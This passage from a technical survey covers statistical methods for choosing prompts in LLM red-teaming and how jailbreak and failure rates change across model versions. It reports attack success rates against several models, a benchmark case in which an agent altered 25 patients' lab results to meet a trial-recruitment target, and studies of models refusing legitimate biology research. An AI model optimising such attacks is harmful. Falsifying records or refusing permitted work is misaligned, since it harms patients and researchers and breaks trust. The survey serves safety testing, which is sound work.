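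Suppose only 5 of the 768 features matter and C = 1. With 10,000 prompts and credit each time a prompt is repeated, the sparse bound falls below T after about 115 tests, compared with 3,500 for the ordinary bound. *Adaptive Sampling for Discovery* applies the result to the case where each prompt counts only once, provided that the pool stays varied enough after any T prompts are removed. The ranking then depends on which five features matter and on their weights, so its entropy is at most about 120 nats, and the bound falls below T after about 1,500 tests instead of 5.4 million.

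These figures depend on favourable conditions. If C is 0.01, each sparse threshold is 100 times as high. The proof also requires the best prompt to have at most s non-zero features. A checklist of tactics could meet this requirement, but an ordinary embedding does not, because nearly all its coordinates are non-zero.

Hao and colleagues' simulations support the theory. In a version of their example with ten features, IDS tested the informative options more often than sparse Thompson sampling and had lower regret. They also simulated 200 random options with 20, 40 or 100 features, where only a tenth of the features mattered. IDS had the lowest regret each time, and its advantage grew with the number of features.

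*Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (Schwartz, Flynn and Neu, 2025) proves a bound that holds for every possible set of sparse weights, whereas the earlier bound holds only on average over a prior. The new bound requires the tester to know s. The paper's selection rule gives extra posterior weight to parameter values under which the choices so far would have been poor, so the tester keeps checking for much better options. The bound grows at nearly the best possible rate both when data are scarce and when they are plentiful, but its constants are large. In the example with 5 relevant features out of 768, it gives no guarantee before about 32 million tests. In simulations of only 1,000 tests, the rule still performed well with 20, 40 and 100 features, whereas which older method did best depended on the number of features.

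### Simulations and chemistry experiments

*Adaptive Sampling for Discovery* tested an approximation of IDS that replaces information gain with a variance and always picks a single option instead of randomizing among several. In simulations with 20, 50 and 100 features, it had lower regret than Thompson sampling, upper-confidence-bound selection and random choice, for both linear and logistic models. It also did well over the first 100 tests on low-rank tables with 900 cells. For any rank above 1, that is too few tests for the low-rank theorem to guarantee anything, so IDS can work well even without a useful bound. But the simulated data came from the same kind of model that the rules assumed, so the simulations did not test the main practical risk, which is that the assumed model is wrong.

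The paper also replayed two sets of recorded chemistry experiments, in which each rule chose reaction conditions and received the yield as its label. The first set has 80 conditions for each of 11 molecules. The second has 330 reactions for each of nine combinations of catalyst and base. All the rules used a linear model. The table gives the average regret across molecules or combinations, calculated from the paper's results:

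| Rule | First set, 17 tests | Second set, 66 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.49 | 24.32 |
| Upper confidence bound | 5.30 | 12.99 |
| Thompson sampling | 4.58 | 11.29 |
| IDS | 3.91 | 10.27 |

The paper reports that IDS made 1.58 more discoveries than random choice in the first set and 14.1 more in the second. These figures match the differences in total yield, so a "discovery" means product equal to one full yield, possibly spread over several reactions. In the second set, Thompson sampling made 13.0 more discoveries than random choice, and IDS added only 1.0. IDS had the lowest regret for all 11 molecules in the first set, but Thompson sampling had lower regret for two of the nine combinations in the second. In one of those two, its regret was 11.8, against 15.6 for IDS.

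The comparison did not include a greedy rule, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from exploration and how much from following the linear model's predictions. The researchers also tuned the settings of all three adaptive rules, which would not be possible in a single campaign. For the second set, they used the features that had been most important in earlier models of the same reactions, but a tester facing an unfamiliar language model would not know in advance which features matter.

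Red-teaming labels are also less informative than yields, which show how well a reaction worked, not just whether it did. The researchers left out molecules that had very low yields under all conditions, and those molecules are the closest parallel in these data to a language model that rarely fails.

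## Selection with neural and other nonlinear failure predictors

Neural networks and other nonlinear predictors can learn patterns that linear and low-rank models miss, such as interference between tricks. However, testers can rarely write down a posterior for such a predictor, so they usually have no formula for the information gain. They can estimate it by drawing many plausible predictors and measuring where their predictions disagree.

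### Information gain from a set of draws

*Adaptive Sampling for Discovery* gives a procedure of this kind, adapted from Russo and Van Roy. At each step, the tester does the following:

1. Draw M plausible predictors f_1, …, f_M, and use each one to predict the failure probability of every remaining prompt.
2. Find the worst remaining prompt under each draw, and group the draws that agree on it.
3. For each prompt x, average the predictions within each group and compute the variance v(x) of these group averages.
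4. Test the prompt with the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to v(x).

The variance that replaces the information gain is

v(x) = Σ_a (M_a/M) × [f̄_a(x) − f̄(x)]²,

where M_a is the number of draws in which prompt a is the worst, f̄_a(x) is the average prediction for x in those draws, and f̄(x) is the average over all draws. The expected regret of x is the average, over all draws, of the highest prediction minus the prediction for x. (The paper's pseudocode picks the highest ratio, but this is evidently a misprint, since IDS minimizes it.)

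Suppose three prompts remain and the tester has drawn four predictors:

| Draw | Encoded | Fictional | Slang | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Encoded |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Encoded |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.10 | Fictional |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Fictional |

Draws 1 and 2 form one group, and draws 3 and 4 form the other. For the fictional prompt, the group averages are 0.40 and 0.80 and the overall average is 0.60, so v = 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04. The highest predictions average 0.75, which gives these results:

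| Prompt | Average prediction | Expected regret | v | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 4.0 |
| Fictional | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Slang | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 | infinite |

Greedy selection would test the encoded prompt. IDS tests the fictional one because the result would be much more useful for determining which of the two is worse. Predictions for the slang prompt vary almost as much across the draws as those for the fictional one, but they average 0.30 in both groups, so v is zero for the slang prompt.

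With 50 draws and 5,000 remaining prompts, each step takes 250,000 predictions. For a small network with 2,000 weights, that is about half a billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in well under a second. The number of predictions grows in proportion to the pool, so a million prompts would take 50 million predictions per step.

The paper proves that the information gain is at least v, but the gain can be much larger, especially when failures are rare. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) explains that variance matches information only loosely, and only when the noise is close to Gaussian and roughly constant, which is not the case for yes-or-no labels. Suppose the identity of the worst prompt determines whether prompt x fails 0% or 2% of the time, with both equally likely. Then v is 0.0001, the same as if the two rates were 49% and 51%, but a test gives about 35 times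 as much information in the first case. Dividing v by p(1 − p), where p is the average prediction, removes most of this distortion.

A large pool causes a different problem when many of its prompts are almost equally bad. Nearly every draw may then have a different worst prompt, so each group's average covers only one or two draws and is mostly noise. For a prompt like the slang one, whose predictions are unrelated to which prompt is worst, v should be zero. If M draws fall into G groups, however, v will be about (G − 1)/M times the ordinary variance of the prompt's predictions. With 50 draws, that is 8% of the variance for 5 groups and 98% for 50 groups. In the second case, the rule favors any prompt the draws disagree about, even if the disagreement is unrelated to which prompt is worst.

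More draws or a coarser target would help. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, suggest looking for the first option, in some fixed order, that is within ε of the best. They simulated Thompson sampling on 5,000 unrelated options with average rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here, setting ε to 0.2 cuts the target's entropy from 12.3 bits to about 3.6. Regret over 1,000 tests fell as ε increased from zero, then rose when ε became too large. A red-teamer could also group the draws by the topic or tactic of each draw's worst prompt.

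### Gaussian processes and neural networks

A Gaussian process treats the scores of any set of prompts as jointly normal, with higher correlations between prompts that have similar features. Suppose two prompts each have an expected severity score of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation between their scores is 0.8. If an exact measurement gives the first prompt a score of 0.7, the second prompt's expected score rises to 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.62, and its standard deviation falls to 0.2 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.12.

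The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of results, so Lee and colleagues fitted theirs to a varied subset of their red-teaming results. Yes-or-no labels need an extra approximation because they are not normally distributed.

An ensemble is a set of networks that a tester trains separately on the same results, usually with random changes to the data so that the networks differ. Each network serves as one draw. Training takes a lot of compute, and Lu and colleagues note that designers typically use no more than ten networks. The predictions of ten networks yield at most ten different worst prompts, so IDS ignores the possibility that some other prompt is the worst.

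Lu and colleagues describe a more general design, the epistemic neural network, which takes a random index as input alongside the prompt. Each value of the index gives a different predictor, so one network can supply many draws. Within each draw, the tester must use the same index for every prompt in the pool. Otherwise the predictions for related prompts no longer vary together, and the tester cannot use the draws to estimate what one prompt's result would reveal about another.

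In a simulated bandit with three options, Lu and colleagues ran IDS with an ensemble of ten small networks. The networks' estimates were widely spread at first and narrowed around the true values as results came in. Once the estimates showed fairly clearly which option was best, IDS did little to refine those for the other two. *Adaptive Sampling for Discovery* left neural predictors to future work.

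### When the draws agree but are wrong

If every draw has the same worst prompt, there is only one group, so v is zero for every prompt. The expected regret of that worst prompt is also zero. With no estimated information to gain, IDS behaves like greedy selection, even if all the draws are wrong.

This can easily happen with networks that share the same data, features and design. *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles* (2021) found that ensembles of networks used in chemistry simulations were prone to shared errors and overconfident predictions, to a degree that depended on the network design and the system under study. IDS also has to separate uncertainty that more tests can reduce from the randomness of the responses. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis and Xu, 2026) cites evidence that the usual way of separating the two breaks down with small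 ensembles or mismatched predictions.

More data does not correct a response model that leaves out something important. Suppose a predictor's only feature is whether a prompt is encoded, but a tenth of encoded prompts fail 80% of the time and the rest never fail, for an average of 8%. After 1,000 tests of randomly chosen encoded prompts, the predictor will estimate a failure probability of about 8% for all of them, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Every draw will be close to 8%, although each encoded prompt's true failure probability is either 80% or zero.

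Adaptive selection can make such an error permanent. If another kind of prompt appears to fail 20% of the time, the rule will mostly select that kind and may never collect the results that would show the predictor's mistake.

### Checks on a random sample

As a safeguard, the tester can reserve a random sample of prompts before the search starts, test them, and keep the results out of the predictor's training data. Suppose the sample has 200 prompts and the 50 draws predict between 8 and 12 failures in total. Chance alone would typically move the actual number by about three. If the sample contains 25 failures, the draws predict too few failures and agree too closely with each other. The tester could then add features, vary the training data more between networks, or choose more tests at random until the predictions improve.

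The sample of 200 prompts uses 1% of a budget of 20,000 tests, but 40% of a budget of 500. It is also weak evidence about rare failures. If 0.5% of responses are failures, the sample has a 37% chance of containing none. Few of the sampled prompts will be among those with the highest predictions, which matter most for IDS.

The tester can check predictions for the selected prompts by recording each one before the test and comparing it with the result. Under a correct posterior, these prompts fail as often as predicted on average, even though the rule picked them for their high predictions. If they consistently fail less often than predicted, the predictor overestimates their failure rate. This check cannot detect failures among prompts that the rule avoids, so the tester still needs a random sample.

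### Learned selection compared with random selection

Three red-teaming systems select prompts in a similar way, although none uses IDS. The earliest, Bayesian red teaming (Lee et al., 2023), used a Gaussian process to predict how offensive a response would be, on a scale from −1 to 1. It chose prompts by expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a prompt's score would exceed a reference level based on earlier results, counting any shortfall as zero. A penalty for similar wording kept the prompts it found diverse.

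When the system searched the pool of a million prompts for BlenderBot-3B, 10.3% of the tests produced failures, compared with 0.8% for random selection. Running the prompts that a classifier ranked as most offensive gave 7.8%, so much of the gain was possible without learning anything from the chatbot. Adding the classifier's rating to the Gaussian process gave 12.4%. In another pool, the ranking gave 41.5% and the combined method 52.5%, while in two others they were nearly equal. A learned rule is therefore worth comparing with a simple fixed ranking as well as with random selection.

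*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses neural Thompson sampling. The system combines a harmful request with a tactic from a large collection and passes both to an attacker model, which writes the prompt. In each trial, the system scores 500 random combinations with a small network, adds random noise to each score, with larger noise for unfamiliar combinations, and picks the combination with the highest total. After a success, it does not use that combination again.

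They ran 10,000 trials against each of three open models. The table gives the share of trials that succeeded, with the number of distinct harmful requests among the successes in brackets:

| Tested model | Random combinations | Thompson sampling, more exploration | Thompson sampling, less exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25% (2,408) | 36% (3,021) | 57% (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 9% (864) | 16% (1,321) | 45% (1,052) |
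| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% (1,763) | 25% (2,240) | 56% (1,900) |

For Llama-3-70B, less exploration produced five times as many successes as random combination but only 1.2 times as many distinct requests, while more exploration produced 1.5 times as many distinct requests as random combination. More exploration is therefore better for a tester who counts each request once. Less exploration produced more successes in total and more distinct tactics, with 2,933 tactics compared with 1,414 for more exploration and 876 for random combination.

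The judge, Llama Guard 2, was another language model, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have produced false positives. Adaptive selection can make these more common because it returns to whatever the judge flags, even when the flag is wrong.

A network trained on one model also worked on another without retraining. With less exploration, the network trained on Mistral-7B succeeded in 25% of trials against Llama-3-70B. Random combinations succeeded in 9%, and a network trained on Llama-3-70B itself succeeded in 45%.

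### How much exploration contributes

Like the chemistry experiments, the main comparisons in both papers lack a greedy rule that uses the same predictor, so they cannot show how much of the gain comes from exploration.

Zymet and colleagues varied the amount of noise. In a run against Mistral-7B, cutting it to a tenth gave a success rate of about 75% by the end. With the full noise, the success rate averaged 36% over the whole run, so the two figures are not directly comparable. An upper-confidence-bound rule with little exploration also reached about 75%. Less exploration seems to have raised the success rate, but the researchers report that their least exploratory setting repeated requests more often. Even a rule with no noise would explore a little in this system, because every trial starts from 500 new random combinations.

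The noise is also a poor measure of the network's errors, because its size depends on how many similar combinations the network has trained on and not on how accurate the predictions were. The noise can therefore shrink as much for a network that keeps making the same mistake as for an accurate one. The system draws the noise separately for each combination, which is enough to choose one, but sampling-based IDS would need joint draws across combinations.

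Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, separated the effect of adaptive selection from that of better prompts. Their bandit chooses among ten styles of attack, and a language model then writes a new prompt in that style. They tested the model with and without special training for writing attacks, and with styles chosen either at random or by the bandit. The table gives success rates against Llama 3.1 8B with one attempt per request:

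| Prompt writer | Random style | Style chosen by the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Without special training | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| With special training | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit raised the success rate by 12.4 percentage points without special training and by 2.9 with it. The test set had 104 requests, so the smaller gain amounts to three requests and could easily be due to chance. Better prompts improved results more than better selection did, and left less room for selection to help. The researchers counted any response without certain refusal phrases as a success, so the successes can include harmless or useless answers.

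This experiment shows the benefit of adapting to results, but it does not isolate the effect of exploration either, because the researchers did not test a purely greedy version of the bandit. The bandit used the best style so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. On six other models, the researchers compared this rule with an upper-confidence-bound rule that explored more. With one attempt per request, the rule that explored less did better on five of the six. With ten attempts, the rule that explored more did better on three, worse on one, and the same on two.

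Against GPT-4o, one style made up 46% of the bandit's choices under one selection rule and 7% under the other. Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the styles the bandit chooses most often reveal a model's particular weaknesses, but a share that depends so much on the selection rule may reflect lucky early results more than a real weakness.

### Prompts written during the search

Lee and colleagues also tested a version that changes words in a prompt before sending it. On the pool of a million prompts, this raised the share of failures from 10.3% to 39.1%. The gain came largely from prompts that were not in the original pool, so it is weak evidence about how well the system selects from a fixed pool.

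Writing new prompts also changes the problem for IDS, because regret has no fixed baseline if the pool keeps growing. In Zymet and colleagues' system, there are about 670 million possible combinations of one request and one tactic, and each trial considers only 500. A combination that the rule does not select will almost certainly never come up again, so there is little value in learning which of the 500 is the worst. IDS would need a more lasting target, such as the topic or tactic that makes the model fail most often, or the worst prompt in a fixed reference set.

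Results are also harder to interpret when one instruction can lead to many different prompts. Suppose 30% of the prompts an attacker model writes from an instruction always cause a failure, and the rest never do. The instruction then has a failure probability of 0.3, but each successful prompt has a failure probability of 1. The tester should therefore save the exact text of every prompt along with the instruction, and train the predictor on the prompt text.

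If the attacker model learns during the search, the success rate of an instruction can change even though the tested model does not. For example, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, train an attacker model by reinforcement learning to produce effective attacks on varied topics. Results from early in such training come from prompts that the attacker model may no longer produce.

### A direct test of information-directed sampling

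There still appears to be no published trial of IDS in language-model red-teaming. The closest large experiment with language models is *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which used a related method to collect preference labels for training. The system used an ensemble to help choose which pairs of responses to send to a judge model that simulated human preferences. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the performance of standard training with 200,000. The tenfold saving in labels is not due to exploration alone, because the new system also updated the model as labels arrived, while the standard method collected all its labels first.

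A direct test would keep the pool, predictor, judge and budget the same and change only the selection rule. Researchers could write 5,000 prompts, run each one 20 times on a single version of a model, and store the 100,000 labelled responses. They could then replay searches of 500 tests from these records, as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury did with the airline agent. Every search would start with the same random tests, and the researchers would choose all settings beforehand using a different model.

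Each rule would help to isolate one part of the method:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Greedy selection and random selection | The value of the predictor |
| Thompson sampling and greedy selection | The value of exploring by random draws |
| IDS and Thompson sampling | The value of weighing regret against information |
| IDS and a version that uses the total variance of the predictions | The value of focusing on which prompt is the worst |

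The main result should be the number of distinct failing prompts, along with the number of different kinds of failure. The effect of IDS may be small, so the researchers would need many replays. If two rules find 100 and 105 failures on average, and each count varies by about 15 between runs, it takes around 140 replays of each rule to detect the difference reliably. These replays would all use the same stored responses, so the researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with other models and pools to see whether the result generalizes.

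## How failures change from one model version to the next

A failure predictor describes the model version that produced its data. After an update, the tester has to decide how much of the predictor to keep, and that depends on what the update changed.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose the pool holds two encoded prompts and two fictional ones. The table shows their failure probabilities on the old version and after three possible updates, each of which halves the average.

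| Prompt | Old version | Every probability halves | Developers fix one prompt | Encoding gets safer, fiction riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Encoded 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Fictional 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Fictional 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If every prompt's failure probability halves, the overall failure rate changes but the ranking of prompts does not. The old predictor's estimates are twice as high as they should be, but it still picks the right prompt.

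If the developers fix the model's failure on one prompt, the ranking changes, and a tester who keeps running that prompt will find no failures. The predictor remains useful for untested prompts, because the model's average failure rate is still higher on encoded prompts than on fictional ones (0.25 against 0.15).

In the last column, the features that predict failure have changed. Both fictional prompts fail more often than before, even though the average failure rate has fallen. The old predictor would choose a prompt that now fails 10% of the time, while another fails 40% of the time.

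Results can also change while the model stays the same, because the judge or the surrounding system changes. In a screening of 7,664 prompts for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), an input filter blocked 794 prompts to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 790, so a new filter setting could change hundreds of results. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a model version that refused to rate a pseudo-scientific statement in all fifteen runs through one interface but scored it every time through another. Such changes may come without notice. In a small check for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from one Claude version passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause, although chance could also explain a single difference.

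The judge's criterion can matter even more. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, developed attacks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models and replayed them on the others. On Gemma 3, 44–46% of the replayed attacks avoided a refusal, but only 4.5–6.7% drew a response that the judge also labelled harmful. In the first edition of the paper, every non-refusal counted as a success. A tester who switched from that criterion to the stricter one between model versions would see failures fall steeply even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. The tester can detect this by using the new judge to relabel stored responses from the old model version.

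### Correct answers that updates lose

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied which questions a model stops answering correctly after an update. They call a question a negative flip if the old version got it right and the new version gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version loses:

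negative flip rate = P(new answer is wrong | old answer was right).

The study covered five updates within model families: Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. All were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each version answered every question once, at temperature zero, on six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple choice), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming). Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but in all 30 the new version failed some questions that the old version had answered correctly.

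Sheng and Lu then looked for signals that could identify the lost answers. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a random lost answer as riskier than a random kept one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their baseline was the new version's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen option or, for longer answers, the average log-probability per word fragment. They added other signals one at a time to a logistic regression and measured the gain on questions it wasn't trained on. One of these, likelihood drift, is how much more probable the new version's answer is under the new version than under the old one.

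The table gives the range across the five updates:

| Benchmark | Correct answers lost | Score from old version's confidence | Score from new version's confidence | Change from adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 25–29% | 0.74–0.84 | 0.82–0.85 | not applicable |
| GPQA | 29–47% | 0.65–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 | not applicable |
| GSM8K | 3–24% | 0.54–0.68 | 0.62–0.78 | −0.07 to +0.04 |
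| MATH | 5–55% | 0.55–0.70 | 0.57–0.68 | −0.01 to +0.08 |
| HumanEval | 10–25% | 0.44–0.64 | 0.42–0.80 | −0.11 to +0.22 |
| MBPP | 10–14% | 0.48–0.70 | 0.62–0.79 | −0.02 to +0.10 |

On multiple-choice questions, the new version's confidence was the strongest predictor, and signals such as the old version's margin between its top two options rarely improved on it. Comparing the two versions' option probabilities gave nearly perfect prediction scores on MMLU-Pro, but this comes close to checking whether the answer changed, and any change from a correct answer is an error.

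Confidence was usually enough on GSM8K too. On MATH, likelihood drift gave clear gains for three of the five updates, and a measure of change in the model's internal representations did best for two. Likelihood drift and a similar comparison of next-word probabilities helped most often on programming tasks.

Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the form of the answer explains the pattern. A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, and confidence measures how sure the model is of it. A model can confidently write a fluent program that fails because of one line, so comparing the versions over the whole text would add information. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the best signal also varied between updates. On HumanEval, likelihood drift raised the score by 0.22 for Gemma and lowered it by 0.11 for Mistral, though these figures are uncertain because each comparison had only 10 to 17 lost answers.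 Combining signals rarely beat the best single one.

The old version's confidence is the most relevant signal for a tester choosing the first prompts to run on a new version, because the other signals require running the new version, and most also require its internal probabilities. Old confidence predicted lost answers well on MMLU-Pro but was often close to chance on programming tasks. In the study's boundary case, the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, average accuracy rose by 29 percentage points. The score on MMLU-Pro was 0.30, which means the lost answers tended to be ones the old version had been confident about. After such a large update, using an old predictor can be worse than using none.

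The scores in the table also depend on knowing which old answers were right. Without that knowledge, the score from new confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to 0.59–0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version, using three pairs of updates and benchmarks. Only one pair showed a clear net gain in accuracy, of 1.8 points.

Comparing one answer from each version can also make chance variation look like a change. If a prompt fails 30% of the time on both versions, one test on each will give different labels 42% of the time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times per version for two of the same updates. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 and 2.8 points, but 21% and 28% of questions changed by more than chance variation, some for the better and some for the worse. For the Llama update, comparing single answers missed 42% of these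 changes, and a quarter of the changes it did show were within chance variation. Larsen found that safety labels also vary between runs.

Both update studies measured accuracy, not safety. Developers change safety behaviour deliberately, often in response to the failures that testers report, so these rates and signals may not apply to red-teaming. The definition still applies, since a tester can count the prompts that the old version handles safely and the new one does not.

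### Old and new agents on the same 40 scenarios

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared successive models on a safety task. The agents work in simulated workplaces where a performance target conflicts with a rule. In one scenario, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model changed the laboratory results of 25 other patients so that they would qualify.

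Each of the 40 scenarios has two wordings, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only states what depends on reaching it. A panel of language models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as an intentional violation. The researchers ran an older and a newer model from each of nine families on the same scenarios. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the 40 scenarios, using the same sample for both models.

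| Family | Versions | Old violation rate | New violation rate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
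| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| MiniMax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max → 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

Violation rates rose for Grok and GPT. The other seven changes in violation rate could be noise, although average severity clearly fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini. With nine comparisons, there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one interval would exclude zero even if nothing had changed, but Grok's result is too far from zero for chance to be a likely explanation.

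Forty scenarios are enough to detect a large regression in a family, but most of the intervals span more than 20 points, so a change of five points would usually go unnoticed. The scenarios are also a stress test, with nearly half set in health care and drug trials, and Li and colleagues warn against reading the rates as estimates of how often deployed agents break rules. Kimi's rate barely moved between versions, but the versions may have failed on different scenarios.

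### How many of the same prompts still fail

Studies that compare individual prompts differ widely on how much failures change between versions. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 biology prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus, five times each. The main failure here is refusing legitimate research. No prompt's majority result changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. With Opus 4.7, all the earlier refusals remained and 23 more prompts drew refusals, 21 of them about harmless human proteins.一 predictor that reused the Opus 4.5 results would have been right about every prompt on 4.6 but missed all 23 new refusals on 4.7. The refusals were so uniform that they may have come from a filter, in which case the system around the model changed and not the model itself.

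*JevBreak* (2026) reports attacks on 981 test points for two versions of one system. Attacks succeeded on both versions at 251 points, only on the older version at 107, only on the newer version at 57, and on neither at 566. The newer version therefore failed at 70% of the points where the older version had failed, and at 9% of the points where the older version had passed. Retesting only the 358 old failures would have found 251 of the newer version's 308 failures and missed the 57 spread among the 623 points that the older version had passed.

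Far less carried over between generations of Gemma. Of the attacks that Mitra developed against Gemma 3, 33.7% succeeded on Gemma 3 and 2.4% on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the successful ones can have kept working. The old attacks did no better on Gemma 4 than plain harmful requests with no attack added, which succeeded 4.6% of the time. The topics most open to attack also changed. Success on cybercrime fell from 83% to 2%, while success on misinformation remained at 53%. These models differ in size and design as well as training, and Mitra ran only three searches per model, so the results are probably a poor guide to the effects of minor updates.

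Topic and tactic can also interact. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran 7,826 harmful requests against Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The success rate across two kinds of attack rose from 2.7% to 8.2%. For child-safety requests, the success rate of an automated search through many rewordings fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while that of a single persuasive rewrite rose from 0.1% to 4.6%. A predictor with separate weights for topic and tactic could not represent both changes. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, so the size of the changes is uncertain.

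### What to keep and what to test again

Old failures are good candidates for the first tests after a minor update, as the *JevBreak* counts show, but the Gemma results suggest giving them little weight after a change of generation.

Broad differences between model families seem to last longer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour was more stable within families than between them, even over several generations. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) ran 726 prompts on two generations of four families, and the families ranked in the same order by failure rate in both generations. The reported changes in failure rate are less reliable, because they do not match the rates listed in the paper and the annotators differed between generations. A family's history can therefore help a tester guess a new version's overall failure rate,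 but not choose prompts.

Remeasuring the overall failure rate takes few tests. If about 20% of prompts fail, 100 randomly chosen tests estimate the rate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Measuring the effects of particular features takes more. If only ten of those 100 prompts are encoded, the standard error of their failure rate is about 13 points, and particular combinations of topic and tactic are even rarer. Fresh tests are most important for these effects, because they determine which prompts the predictor selects and can reverse while the overall rate improves.

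*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of prompts and a fresh one. On the fixed set, the tester can measure

D = P(outcome on the new version ≠ outcome on the old version).

In the *JevBreak* data, D is 17%, although the overall failure rate fell by only 5 percentage points. The fixed set should include prompts that the old version passed, since a set of only old failures cannot reveal new ones. Running each prompt several times on both versions helps separate real changes from chance.

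## Choosing prompts when the tested model will change

Ordinary IDS values information about which prompt is currently the worst. If developers then update the tested model and another prompt becomes the worst, the tester has found fewer failures in exchange for knowledge that later tests cannot use. IDS does not account for the chance of an update, so it makes the same tradeoff even when a retraining is imminent.

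### When to pay for a probe

In the earlier example with families A and B, the probe scores 0.05 on average, 0.35 less than an ordinary test. But it reveals which family is worse, and knowing this raises the average score of each later test by 0.2, from 0.4 to 0.6.

Suppose that after the probe, r tests remain on this version and m tests on the next. With probability q, the update redraws the answer, so that A and B are again equally likely to be the worse family. Otherwise the answer stays the same. Probing then pays if

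0.2 × (r + (1 − q)m) > 0.35.

For r = 1 and m = 10, this means q must be below 0.925. If the update comes right after the probe and always redraws the answer (r = 0 and q = 1), probing is never worthwhile. Ordinary IDS would still run the probe with probability 0.29, giving an average loss of 0.10.

The formula omits the information gained from ordinary tests, so it overstates the probe's value. If no update is coming, probing is worthwhile under the formula when at least two more tests remain, whereas the minimum was four in the earlier comparison with greedy selection.

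The formula also compares probing now with never probing, but a tester can often wait and run the probe on the new version. The table gives the expected total score for r = 1 and m = 10, which makes twelve tests including the probe, again ignoring what ordinary tests teach:

| Plan | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe now | 6.45 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Probe at the start of the next version | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
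| Never probe | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.80 |

Probing now is best only if q is below 0.2. If q is higher, the tester should use the last two tests of the old version on ordinary prompts and probe after the update, as long as the probe still works then.

Testers can estimate q from past updates. In the *JevBreak* counts, 70% of the test points that failed on the older version also failed on the newer one, as did 9% of those that had passed. If each test point either keeps its old result or gets a fresh draw, the chance of a fresh draw is 1 − (0.70 − 0.09) = 0.39. At that value, waiting is better. But this estimate applies to single test points, and the answer to a broader question, such as which family is worse, may stay the same for longer.

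### Predictive sampling

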